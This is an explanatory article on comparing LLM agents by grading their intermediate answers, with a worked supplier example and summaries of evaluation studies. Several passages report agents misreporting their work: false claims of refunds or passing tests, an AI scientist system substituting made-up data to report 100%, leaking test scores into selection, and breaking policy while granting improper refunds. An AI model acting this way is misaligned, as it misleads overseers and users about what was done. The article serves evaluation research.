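# Comparing LLM agents whose final outputs look alike: blinded grading of intermediate answers

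## What is the difference between grading a final output and grading intermediate answers?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. People comparing two agents usually give both the same tasks and grade the final output, such as a report, a program or a booking. They can instead grade the intermediate answers, meaning the conclusions an agent reaches on smaller questions along the way, and judge each one separately. This takes more work, but it is useful because two agents can produce similar final outputs after doing work of very different quality.

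### From a task to a final summary

People disagree about how much independence a system needs before it counts as an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in code, and an agent if the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses a looser definition, which covers systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and use tools as needed. Either definition works for comparing agents. The important point is that an evaluator always tests the model and its software as one unit, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so the same model inside two different pieces of software makes two different agents.

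An LLM agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a request for a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a step limit.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a real run of this kind, in which a user asks about companies that were building AI agents in 2025. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it, because the software truncates the agent's working text when it grows too long. The lead agent then creates several subagents and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent searches, uses the results to adjust its next search, and returns a list of companies. The lead agent combines the lists and decides whether it needs another round. When it has enough, a separate agent matches the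 claims in the report to their sources, and the user gets the finished text.

The user sees only that text. The trajectory, sometimes called a transcript or a trace, is the complete record of one run: messages, tool calls, tool results, intermediate answers and final output. Trajectories for the same task can differ greatly even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic notes that one agent might consult three sources and another ten, and both might reach the right answer.

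### Two agents and one supplier

Suppose a firm that makes garden furniture buys its steel fittings from one supplier and has an offer from another. The manager asks an agent, A, whether the firm should change supplier. A can open the firm's invoices, its current contract, the new offer and the delivery records of both suppliers. The manager also wants answers to five sub-questions:

1. What does the firm pay per fitting now, delivery included?
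2. What would the new supplier charge per fitting for the same volume?
3. How reliably does each supplier deliver on time?
4. What would the change itself cost, in exit fees and testing?
5. How many months of savings would it take to recover that cost?

For the first sub-question, A opens the invoices, runs a short calculation and states a price. That statement is an intermediate answer, which is an agent's reply to one sub-question on the way to its final output. Unlike the third sub-question, the fifth cannot be answered without using the answers to the first, second and fourth. When A has dealt with all five, it writes one paragraph recommending that the firm change supplier, on the grounds that the lower price will soon pay for the switch and that deliveries should not suffer. This paragraph is A's final summary, the closing text in which an agent reports its conclusion to the user.

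The manager then gives a different agent, B, the same files and the same five sub-questions. The manager fixes the sub-questions in advance because the two agents would otherwise probably divide the problem differently, and their answers couldn't be matched up. B also recommends the change, for similar reasons and in a paragraph of similar length and tone. From the two paragraphs alone, the manager would have no grounds for preferring either agent.

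Are A and B equally good, and how would one find out?

### Outcome, summary and answers

What an agent reports can differ from what it has done. A flight-booking agent may end its run by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but it has done so only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic uses this example to define the outcome as the state of affairs at the end of a run. An evaluator can check such an outcome with a database query, without reading the agent's prose.

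Agents report success on tasks they have failed often enough to matter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a public set of simulated tasks in which a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. In one failure of the kind Advani describes, the agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. Of 393 failed runs in the airline tasks, 45% ended with a false claim of success. In another 38%, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer over to a person, and the remaining 17% were unclear. The false claims occurred in about one in ten of all 1,797 airline runs.

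The rate was far lower in the telecom tasks, at 3% of failures, possibly because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since the data include just one domain of that type, with 15 false claims.

An agent can also complete a task without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move through an environment and have to report when they have finished. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. Usually it kept navigating instead. An evaluator who graded only the reports would have marked down those 201 successful episodes.

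The supplier question barely has an outcome in this sense. When A finishes, it has produced only a paragraph for the manager to read. The firm will learn in a year or so whether the change was wise, but by then steel prices will have moved, and it will be hard to tell how much credit the advice deserves. Research and analysis tasks are often like this. Anthropic observes that experts may disagree even about whether a piece of research is comprehensive. With no database to query, the evaluator can grade the final summary, the intermediate answers, or both.

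Intermediate answers help show process quality, which is how well the agent did the work leading to its final output, regardless of whether that output is right. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a paper on coding agents, gives the usual argument for examining process quality, which is that a correct result may come from a fragile or poorly grounded process, and an incorrect one may still contain evidence of where the work went wrong. For example, A and B may recommend the same supplier even if A took the current price from last month's invoices and B took it from an expired price list, but the firm would have good reason to trust A more with its next decision.

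Some evaluators use a finer unit and grade every action. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses human labels for the individual steps of tool-using agents. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer, and its judges must decide for each step which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time and whether the agent made any progress. A single run can have hundreds of steps. An intermediate answer is a coarser unit, since an agent may run twenty searches to arrive at one stated price. A person who knows the subject can check that price against the invoices without retracing the searches. Grading intermediate answers thus falls roughly between grading the final output and grading every step, and Anthropic, which often prefers grading what an agent produced to grading its path, need not object to it in principle.

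### Rubrics

The grader can be a program, another language model or a person. Programs are cheap and consistent but tend to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Language models handle free text better but need to be calibrated against human graders. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. What counts as a good free-text answer is usually defined in a rubric, a written list of criteria with the points each can earn and a description of each score level.

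Rubrics come from educational testing, where they turn a teacher's sense of quality into criteria another teacher can apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of their use with language models, requires the criteria to be explicit, organised, separable and independently checkable. *RubricHub* (2026) represents a rubric as a set of criteria, each paired with a weight for its importance.

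ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions that *Autorubric* (2026) describes in detail, shows what this looks like in practice. Every question has its own rubric, with about 14 yes-or-no criteria on average. Core findings have a weight of 3, supporting points 2 and optional details 1. The score is the weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

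Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. In a rubric with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the core criterion (weight 3) and one supporting criterion (weight 2) scores 5/8, or 0.625.

Other rubrics use graded scales. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), physicians scored AI-written health summaries from 1 to 5 on context, personalization, justifiability, relevance and harm. The rubric for Anthropic's research system covers factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and tool efficiency. Unlike the other criteria, tool efficiency requires the grader to see the trajectory, because the finished report doesn't show whether the agent used its tools a reasonable number of times.

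### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Graders can either score each answer on a fixed scale (absolute rating) or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one (pairwise choice).

According to *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), choosing between two answers is simpler than giving each an absolute score, and it produces more agreement between graders. On Chatbot Arena, a well-known public ranking of language models, for example, people vote between pairs of replies, and a rating system borrowed from chess uses the votes to rank the models.

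Choosing the better of two answers does not show how good either one is, or how much better the winner is. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, point out that pairwise methods often cannot give an individual text an absolute score, which a pass mark requires. If A and B both get the current price wrong, a grader who has to choose will still name a winner, and the manager will not learn that neither price is safe to use.

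Graders can compare responses side by side and still score each one. Physicians in the wearable-health study did this with three responses at a time, which gave the researchers both absolute scores and win rates. *MENLO* (2025) tested a similar method with language models as graders. Showing the grader two responses together and asking for a score for each improved its grading more than supplying three graded examples did. It is unclear whether human graders gain as much, and the method has the drawback that a mediocre answer may look better next to a bad one.

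### Blinding and "masking"

Blinding means withholding from graders information that could sway them, such as which agent wrote an answer. If graders know that A is the expensive new agent and B the one it is meant to replace, that knowledge may affect their scores. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for reporting clinical trials, credits the first use of blinding to Benjamin Franklin. He showed that mesmerism, a fashionable treatment of the time, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it.

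Blinding matters most where the measurement involves judgement. In the guideline's examples, an assessor's expectations can influence a rating of pain but are unlikely to affect a record of death. Similarly, checking whether an agent's reservation is in the database requires no judgement, but a grader's sympathies can influence a rating of "well supported by the invoices". It also helps to specify what the graders do not know. The physicians in the wearable-health study did not see the predictions of the model underlying the summaries, because the researchers feared that those predictions would anchor the physicians' judgement.

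Medical writers often call blinding "masking". *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a companion guideline for trial protocols, treats the two words as synonyms and notes that some people prefer "masking" because "blind" also describes a medical condition. Writers have never agreed on one term. *Who knew?*, an article on the term "double-blind", cites some authors who use both words interchangeably and others who insist on one or the other.

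A masking effect occurs when the material chosen for grading hides a real difference between agents. Evaluation researchers already use the verb in roughly this sense, as when *Done, But Not Sure* refers to failures that an aggregate success rate "would mask". Masking in the medical sense, or blinding, protects a comparison, but even when done well it does not prevent a masking effect from spoiling the comparison. Graders who did not know which agent was which, and who read only the two paragraphs about the supplier, could be perfectly impartial and still miss every difference between A's five answers and B's.

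## How can a final summary hide a difference between two agents?

In the supplier example, a difference between A's and B's intermediate answers could disappear in several ways before the final summaries, even if neither agent is deceptive.

### What the summary leaves out

An agent can take dozens of actions and report only a handful. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured this in 5,115 sessions that developers had recorded while using coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median closing message made four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the mix of actions from the message alone recovered about a fifth of it.

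A summary has to be shorter than the log, so low coverage is not a fault in itself. But coverage barely varied with how well the session had gone, so a reader could not have used low coverage to identify a bad session. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the message omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its closing message resembled that plan rather than the log. Two agents that begin with the same sensible plan could therefore write similar closing messages even if only one of them followed it. In one session, the log contains only text searches over the test files and no test run, yet the agent reported "All tests pass", which an agent that had run the tests could also have written.

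In data analysis, an agent may report a correct result after silently altering its data table or using the wrong control variables, according to the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025). Anyone who later uses the altered table may get a wrong result.

### Wrong answers that do no damage

A recommendation often rests on more evidence than it needs. Suppose B misreads the delivery records and concludes that the new supplier is often late. If the prices, the exit fees and the payback period all favour switching, B may still recommend it, because those answers outweigh the wrong one.

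Developers use the same effect deliberately in a technique called self-consistency, in which a model works through one problem several times and returns the most common answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this works because complex problems typically have several routes to the right answer. The technique makes the final answer more reliable, but also a worse guide to the quality of any single attempt.

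Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the firm now pays $4.50 per fitting and the new supplier would charge $3.90, both including 50 cents for delivery. B forgets delivery both times and states $4.00 and $3.40. Both intermediate answers are wrong, but the saving is still 60 cents, so the payback period and the recommendation are right. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists cancelling errors and memorisation among the reasons why we cannot identify sound reasoning from the accuracy of final answers.

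Software testers call this coincidental correctness: a faulty program happens to produce the right output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes a measure of how easily it can happen, which Clark and Hierons named squeeziness. It is the information lost between a function's input and its output:

squeeziness = H(input) − H(output)

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Five answers that can each be right or wrong make 32 possible patterns, and if all 32 are equally likely, H(input) is 5 bits. Recording only whether most of the answers are right leaves two equally likely results, or 1 bit, so four bits are lost before grading starts.

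Not every error that is missing from the final summary is a sign of poor work. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced mistakes through the written reasoning of three openly available models and found that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. An agent that tries a bad idea and drops it has arguably worked well, which is a reason to grade the answers an agent commits to rather than every idea it considers.

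### Knowing the answer already

An agent can search badly and still be right because its underlying model learned the answer in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested for this by removing the search tools on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. With four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%.

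With the tools restored, the two models averaged almost the same, 60.4% and 61.4%. The researchers then had people write 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of these correctly. With search, MiniMax M2.5 scored 28.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.3%. The one-point difference on the old questions had hidden a ten-point difference in finding obscure, recent facts.

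Models' training data contains plenty of business advice but none of the garden-furniture firm's invoices. A model can therefore write a persuasive paragraph in favour of a cheaper supplier without opening a file, and on many such questions the advice will be correct.

One remedy is to have a model with less prior knowledge write the final answers. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used the same model to write every answer from the evidence that its search agents had collected. Without any evidence, a DeepSeek model gave exactly the right answer to 36.65% of the questions and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B because, with the DeepSeek model, they could not have told whether better answers came from better searching or from the writer's prior knowledge.

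A correct final answer can also hide an error within a single piece of reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' written working on maths problems. On the easier of two problem sets, models of the R1 family reached the right answer in 55–78% of cases while the planted error stayed uncorrected in the text, so those answers did not come from the written working.

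### Similar prose

Different language models also tend to say similar things. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' replies to 100 open-ended requests using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. The average similarity between two models ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair, and some replies shared long stretches of wording. If A and B both mention a lower price, a quick payback and steady deliveries, the manager may be reading the points that business recommendations usually make rather than what either agent found.

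Newer evidence makes this mechanism look weaker than those figures suggest. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar pairs of replies were. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it only 2 out of 5. Across 18 models, the replies were alike in general content but differed much more in wording, use of headings, and how they opened and closed.

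A final summary probably hides the most when two agents use the same model inside different software, because the same model then writes both summaries. This problem may also be getting worse. Qiu and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, each model's replies became more like one another on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models' replies became less alike on 14 of 21.

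### Scales with no room at the top

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch near the top of a scale, so that better work cannot earn a better score. Kassis (2026) ran into one in *MIMEO* when testing whether a file compiled from an expert's public work would improve a coding agent's judgement. On engineering tasks with planted problems, the agent found 94–97% of the problems in every condition, with or without the file, which left little room for any improvement to show. The file may have done nothing for the agent's judgement, or it may have helped in ways that only harder tasks would reveal.

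A coarse scoring scale can also hide a difference. *MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) scored models on finding links between unrelated things, such as an armadillo and Kevlar (both protect). Correct answers got similar marks, typically 4, when each answer was scored as a whole from 0 to 4. Scoring the steps separately gave such answers different marks, for instance 1.3 and 1.8.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models have reached a ceiling and their scores no longer differ significantly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) investigates why this happens, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out an index for it:

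S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap in scores among the top models (usually five), divided by the standard error of that gap. A gap of two standard errors gives a saturation index of 0.02 (low), and a gap of a quarter of a standard error gives 0.94 (very high). But a small, noisy test has a large standard error, so a high index may only mean that the test had too few questions.

Ceilings can also exaggerate an effect. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of maths problems in many languages, estimated how the influence of one language feature depends on model size. A quarter of its combinations of model and language scored above 90%. When the researchers removed these, the estimate shrank from −0.265 to −0.188, and they concluded that the ceiling had produced between a quarter and a third of the original effect. A ceiling could similarly distort a comparison of agents. If A is already at the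 ceiling on easy tasks, its score there understates its ability, so its measured drop on harder tasks will be too small. A may then seem less affected by difficulty than B even if the harder tasks hurt both equally.

Human ratings are also less reliable when nearly every score is high, because small differences in the raters' strictness then make up much of the remaining variation. In *PsychAgent* (2026), which evaluated an AI counsellor, two raters' scores for "Perception" clustered near the top of the scale. They also agreed least on Perception, with a weighted kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.546, against 0.675 overall.

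### How a 20-point gap shrinks to 3

Suppose the manager gives A and B many questions like the one about the supplier, each with five sub-questions. Each of A's intermediate answers has a 90% chance of being right, and each of B's has a 70% chance, independently of the others. An agent's recommendation is right if at least three of its five answers are right. If fewer are right, the recommendation still has an 80% chance of being right because of the model's prior knowledge.

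The probability of exactly k right answers out of five is

C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

where p is the probability that a single answer is right and C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from five. For A and k = 4, this is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328. The other values follow in the same way.

| Right answers out of five | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.309 |
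| At least 3 | 0.991 | 0.837 |

A therefore falls short of three right answers on about 0.9% of questions and B on 16.3%. Prior knowledge rescues 80% of those cases:

A: 0.991 + 0.009 × 0.8 = 0.998

B: 0.837 + 0.163 × 0.8 = 0.967

The agents differ by 20 points on each intermediate answer but by only 3 points on the recommendation. Prior knowledge accounts for most of this reduction. Outvoting alone would reduce the gap to about 15 points, and the 80% rule then reduces it to a fifth of that.

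B gets the recommendation right but at least one intermediate answer wrong on 80% of questions, compared with 41% for A. This example is invented, but real models can also show a wide gap between right results and sound work. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models got 80.1% of a set of olympiad problems right but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%.

The remaining 3-point difference is real and would show up with enough questions. Over a thousand questions, A would give about 2 wrong recommendations and B about 33. Over twenty questions, there is a roughly even chance that neither agent would give any.

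The assumption that the five answers are independent is false here, since the payback period depends on both prices and the cost of changing. But even if the answers were always right or wrong together, the recommendations would be right 98% and 94% of the time, a gap of only 4 points. The three-out-of-five rule is a cruder assumption, because in practice one badly wrong price could reverse the recommendation by itself.

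The rule also hides differences only between agents that are fairly good. If A's intermediate answers were right 60% of the time and B's 40%, at least three of the five would be right on 68% of A's questions and 32% of B's. Outvoting would then widen the gap from 20 percentage points to 37. If the summary still had an 80% chance of being right when fewer than three answers were, the gap would shrink to 7 points.

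### The data-processing inequality

There is a general reason why a summary cannot reveal more than the full record. On a given task, an agent may produce any of a great many trajectories, each with some probability. One way to measure how far apart two agents are is the total variation distance between their probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

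TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|, taken over all events E

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose agent A or B and shows a judge one record from that agent. The best possible judge, who knows both distributions, will name the right agent with probability (1 + TV)/2.

Now take any event that concerns only the summary, such as "the summary recommends the new supplier". The summary is part of the trajectory, so this is also an event about the trajectory. Anyone looking for the event on which A and B differ most can therefore consider every summary event, plus all the events that involve the rest of the record. The larger search cannot end with a smaller maximum, so

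TV(summaries) ≤ TV(trajectories)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger* (2022) states that processing cannot make probability distributions more distinguishable. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) states the inequality for a family of distances, and for random processing as well as simple deletion.

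In the supplier calculation, the event that best separates the agents is getting all five answers right, which has a probability of 0.590 for A and 0.168 for B. The distance between the agents is therefore 0.422, so an ideal judge who knew which answers were right could name the agent from a single run 71% of the time. If the judge knew only whether the recommendation was right, the distance would be 0.031 and the judge would succeed 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

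Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. For four of the six types of fault, the reply to the customer stayed exactly the same. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these four types and none of 100 correct runs.

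### What the inequality does not show

The inequality does not guarantee that a summary loses anything. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) discusses Dobrushin's coefficient, the largest share of a total variation distance that can survive a given processing step. In the supplier calculation, going from the five answers to a right or wrong recommendation has a coefficient of 0.2, because the chance of a right recommendation ranges only from 80% to 100%. But reducing a trajectory to its summary has a coefficient of 1 whenever two trajectories can end in different summaries. The whole difference between two agents can therefore survive in their summaries, but finding out whether it does for a particular pair requires measuring them.

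It also concerns what a judge with unlimited time and skill could distinguish. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute, and under that definition processing can create information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same distinction between what data contain in theory and what anyone can extract from them in practice. The manager may learn more from a clear statement of the price per fitting than from 200 invoices that nobody will read, even though the invoices determine the price.

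Mohammadi also gives an example of this. A smaller language model received the full record and the same instruction to check each step. It flagged nearly all the faulty runs but also every correct one, so it could not tell them apart even with the full record. People have trouble too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which participants found raw records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check, and a small study in which software engineers paid less attention as a task went on. A tired grader reading a 60-step log may well do worse than a fresh one reading a paragraph.

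A distinguishable difference also doesn't have to be a difference in quality. If A always begins its searches with the firm's name and B never does, their trajectories have a distance of 1 and anyone can tell them apart, but the manager learns nothing about which agent to trust.

Intermediate answers and the summary are both parts of the trajectory, so the inequality implies that neither can distinguish the agents better than the full trajectory does. It doesn't imply that the answers distinguish them better than the summary. A grader who sees only the answers could therefore have less information about the agents than one who sees only the summary, but a grader who sees both always has at least as much.

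### "They look alike" is a claim too

The masking effect is a concern only if the summaries really are alike, and one manager's impression of two paragraphs is weak evidence that they are. Whether outputs seem alike depends on who reads them and which outputs they read. In the study by Kassis, language models tried to identify which of four experts' files the agent was using. They were right 63–92% of the time on short, open questions, but only 25–31% of the time on the engineering tasks, where guessing would give 25%. An evaluator who saw only the engineering answers might have concluded that the file left no trace on the agent's writing.

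Two sets of scores may show no significant difference simply because there are too few scores. An equivalence test gives positive evidence that they are similar by checking whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions on a five-point scale for closeness to an expert's reference answer. Eight of the models did not differ significantly. All 28 pairs among them passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points, and 24 passed with a margin of 3 points.

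But those eight models had average ratings of only about 1.8 to 1.9 out of 5. Scores bunch together near either end of a scale, so two answers that depart from the reference in quite different ways can both get a 2. Kassis had the same problem near the top of the scale. An equivalence test ruled out a ten-point difference in the share of problems found, but on those tasks the agent without a file already found at least 95%. Before saying that A's and B's summaries are equally good, the manager would want to see them score within a stated margin on a scale where a better summary could have scored higher and a worse one lower.

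## How often do similar results conceal different work?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Doing so would require many pairs of agents whose final outputs graders could not tell apart, and grades for the work behind each output. Researchers have instead measured how well an auditor can detect bad work from the final output, how many successful runs broke a rule along the way, and how closely scores for steps match scores for results. The gaps between results and the work behind them are often large, although several of the most prominent figures partly reflect how the studies were designed.

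### Detecting flaws in AI-written research

An AI scientist system is an agent that takes a research task, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether an auditor could spot four kinds of flaw in the work of two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The first is inappropriate benchmark selection, which means choosing datasets on which it is easy to score well. The second is data leakage, which means letting test data into the training data. The third is metric misuse, which means reporting whichever measure makes the results look best. The fourth is post-hoc selection, which means trying many experiments on the test data and reporting the best one.

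For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project once from the finished paper alone and once from the paper with the logs and code. A false positive is a sound project that the auditor flagged.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False positives, paper alone | False positives, with logs and code |
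|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects. That error rate would be a serious problem wherever flaws are uncommon. If one project in ten had a given flaw, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 out of 100 projects and wrongly flag 27.

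The biggest improvement in the table, for data leakage, is also the least informative. Neither system leaked test data during the main experiments, so the researchers made the faulty cases by hand. They edited the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers, and if they didn't, no auditor could have found the leak from the papers alone. They also made some of the metric misuse cases by hand.

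Benchmark selection and post-hoc selection, with gains of 15 and 16.5 points, are better evidence because the systems showed those problems without help. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four flaws, which seems too low for these two. With 200 projects in each condition, a rise from 57.5% to 72.5% gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is still reasonable evidence that the logs and code helped.

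In one experiment, Agent Laboratory could choose from a list of 20 datasets. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four, however the list was ordered. A reader of the resulting paper would see four dataset names and have no reason to suspect that they were just the first four on the list.

In another experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a valid method could score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data, and the papers did not always mention this.

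Both systems also let test scores influence which version of a project they selected, but The AI Scientist v2 did so far more than Agent Laboratory, a difference that their papers would not reveal. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection mechanism five versions of a project and swapped the test scores so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that version 49% of the time, up from 0% before the swap, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

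### Successful runs that broke a rule

Researchers can count hidden faults in customer-service tasks because each task comes with a written company policy. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of the simulated tasks that Advani studied. The models acted as agents for an online shop and an airline, and attempted every task four times.

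Cao and colleagues added six conditions to the usual database check. The agent had to follow the policy, describe the policy accurately, do what it claimed to have done, report data correctly, respect the customer's stated wishes, and answer the customer's questions. Failing any condition disqualified the run.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes disqualified |
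|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes therefore involved a violation. In retail, GPT-5 led Mistral by 11 points on the ordinary success rate and by 42 points once violations counted. Kimi also overtook Mistral in retail, but no other rankings changed there or in the airline tasks.

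The models failed in different ways. In the airline tasks, Mistral often miscalculated refunds or invented flight details, while 78% of Kimi's violations consisted of misstating or breaching the policy. GPT-5 tended to agree to an action, get the customer's confirmation and then never make the tool call. A firm would want to guard against each of these failures differently, but it can't tell from the success rate which one to expect.

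The main worry about these numbers is that GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of other models. People checked a sample of 150 judgements and agreed with 89%. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had disqualified and upheld about 94–95% of the disqualifications. But both checks began with violations that GPT-5 had reported, so they could find false accusations but not violations it had missed. If GPT-5 was lenient with its own runs, these checks would not have shown it. The reversal between Kimi and Mistral is safer, since neither was the judge.

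The all-or-nothing rule also makes the totals look dramatic, because an agent that misdescribes a baggage rule fails the whole run, just like one that issues a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by how much harm they could do.

Some of the violations may have come from the tasks. Cao and colleagues found cases in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found many more problems of this kind in tau-bench's airline tasks. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed and on which stronger agents did relatively badly, had language models read the logs, and then checked each task by hand.

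They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. An agent could succeed on the other nine only by breaking the company's policy, for instance by making a cancellation that the policy forbids. If Cao and colleagues used the same version of the tasks, a few of the airline violations they reported were probably unavoidable. This would not affect the retail results.

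Leaving out the 25 of 50 tasks judged faulty raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. (Pass^5 is the share of tasks that an agent would get right five times out of five.) Kirgis and colleagues take this to mean that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' ability. That conclusion depends on whether the excluded tasks really are faulty. Average pass^5 on them must have been around 1.6%, and removing half of a test's tasks will roughly double the score if agents almost always fail the removed tasks, faulty or not. A team at Amazon separately checked all 50 tasks and reached the same verdict on 41, which is fairly reassuring.

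Pass rates can also hide differences between failures. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to make an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An agent scores zero whether it fails to help or gives away the firm's money. However, this comparison covers only 13 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues picked this pair because the contrast was striking.

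### Verdicts without evidence

Research and web agents can reach a conclusion without finding the evidence for it. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, built tasks in which the first page an agent sees often points to the wrong decision. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the customer's order history. Eight models worked as agents on a sample of 115 tasks, which involved reviewing Wikipedia edits, handling shop refunds and moderating Reddit posts.

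The agents mostly did not investigate. On the Wikipedia tasks they visited about 30% of the pages they needed, and much of that was the opening page, which loads automatically. They still scored between 41% and 62% for their verdicts. An agent could do fairly well by reading the opening page and making a sensible guess, since there were only four possible verdicts and a wrong one earned 80% of the credit if it had much the same practical effect as the right one.

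Sakib and colleagues found that agents also invented facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs. They used a program to compare the numbers, names and links in an agent's reasoning with the known facts and the pages the agent had visited. The true rate could be lower, because such a program can easily mistake a figure that an agent has correctly worked out for an invented one.

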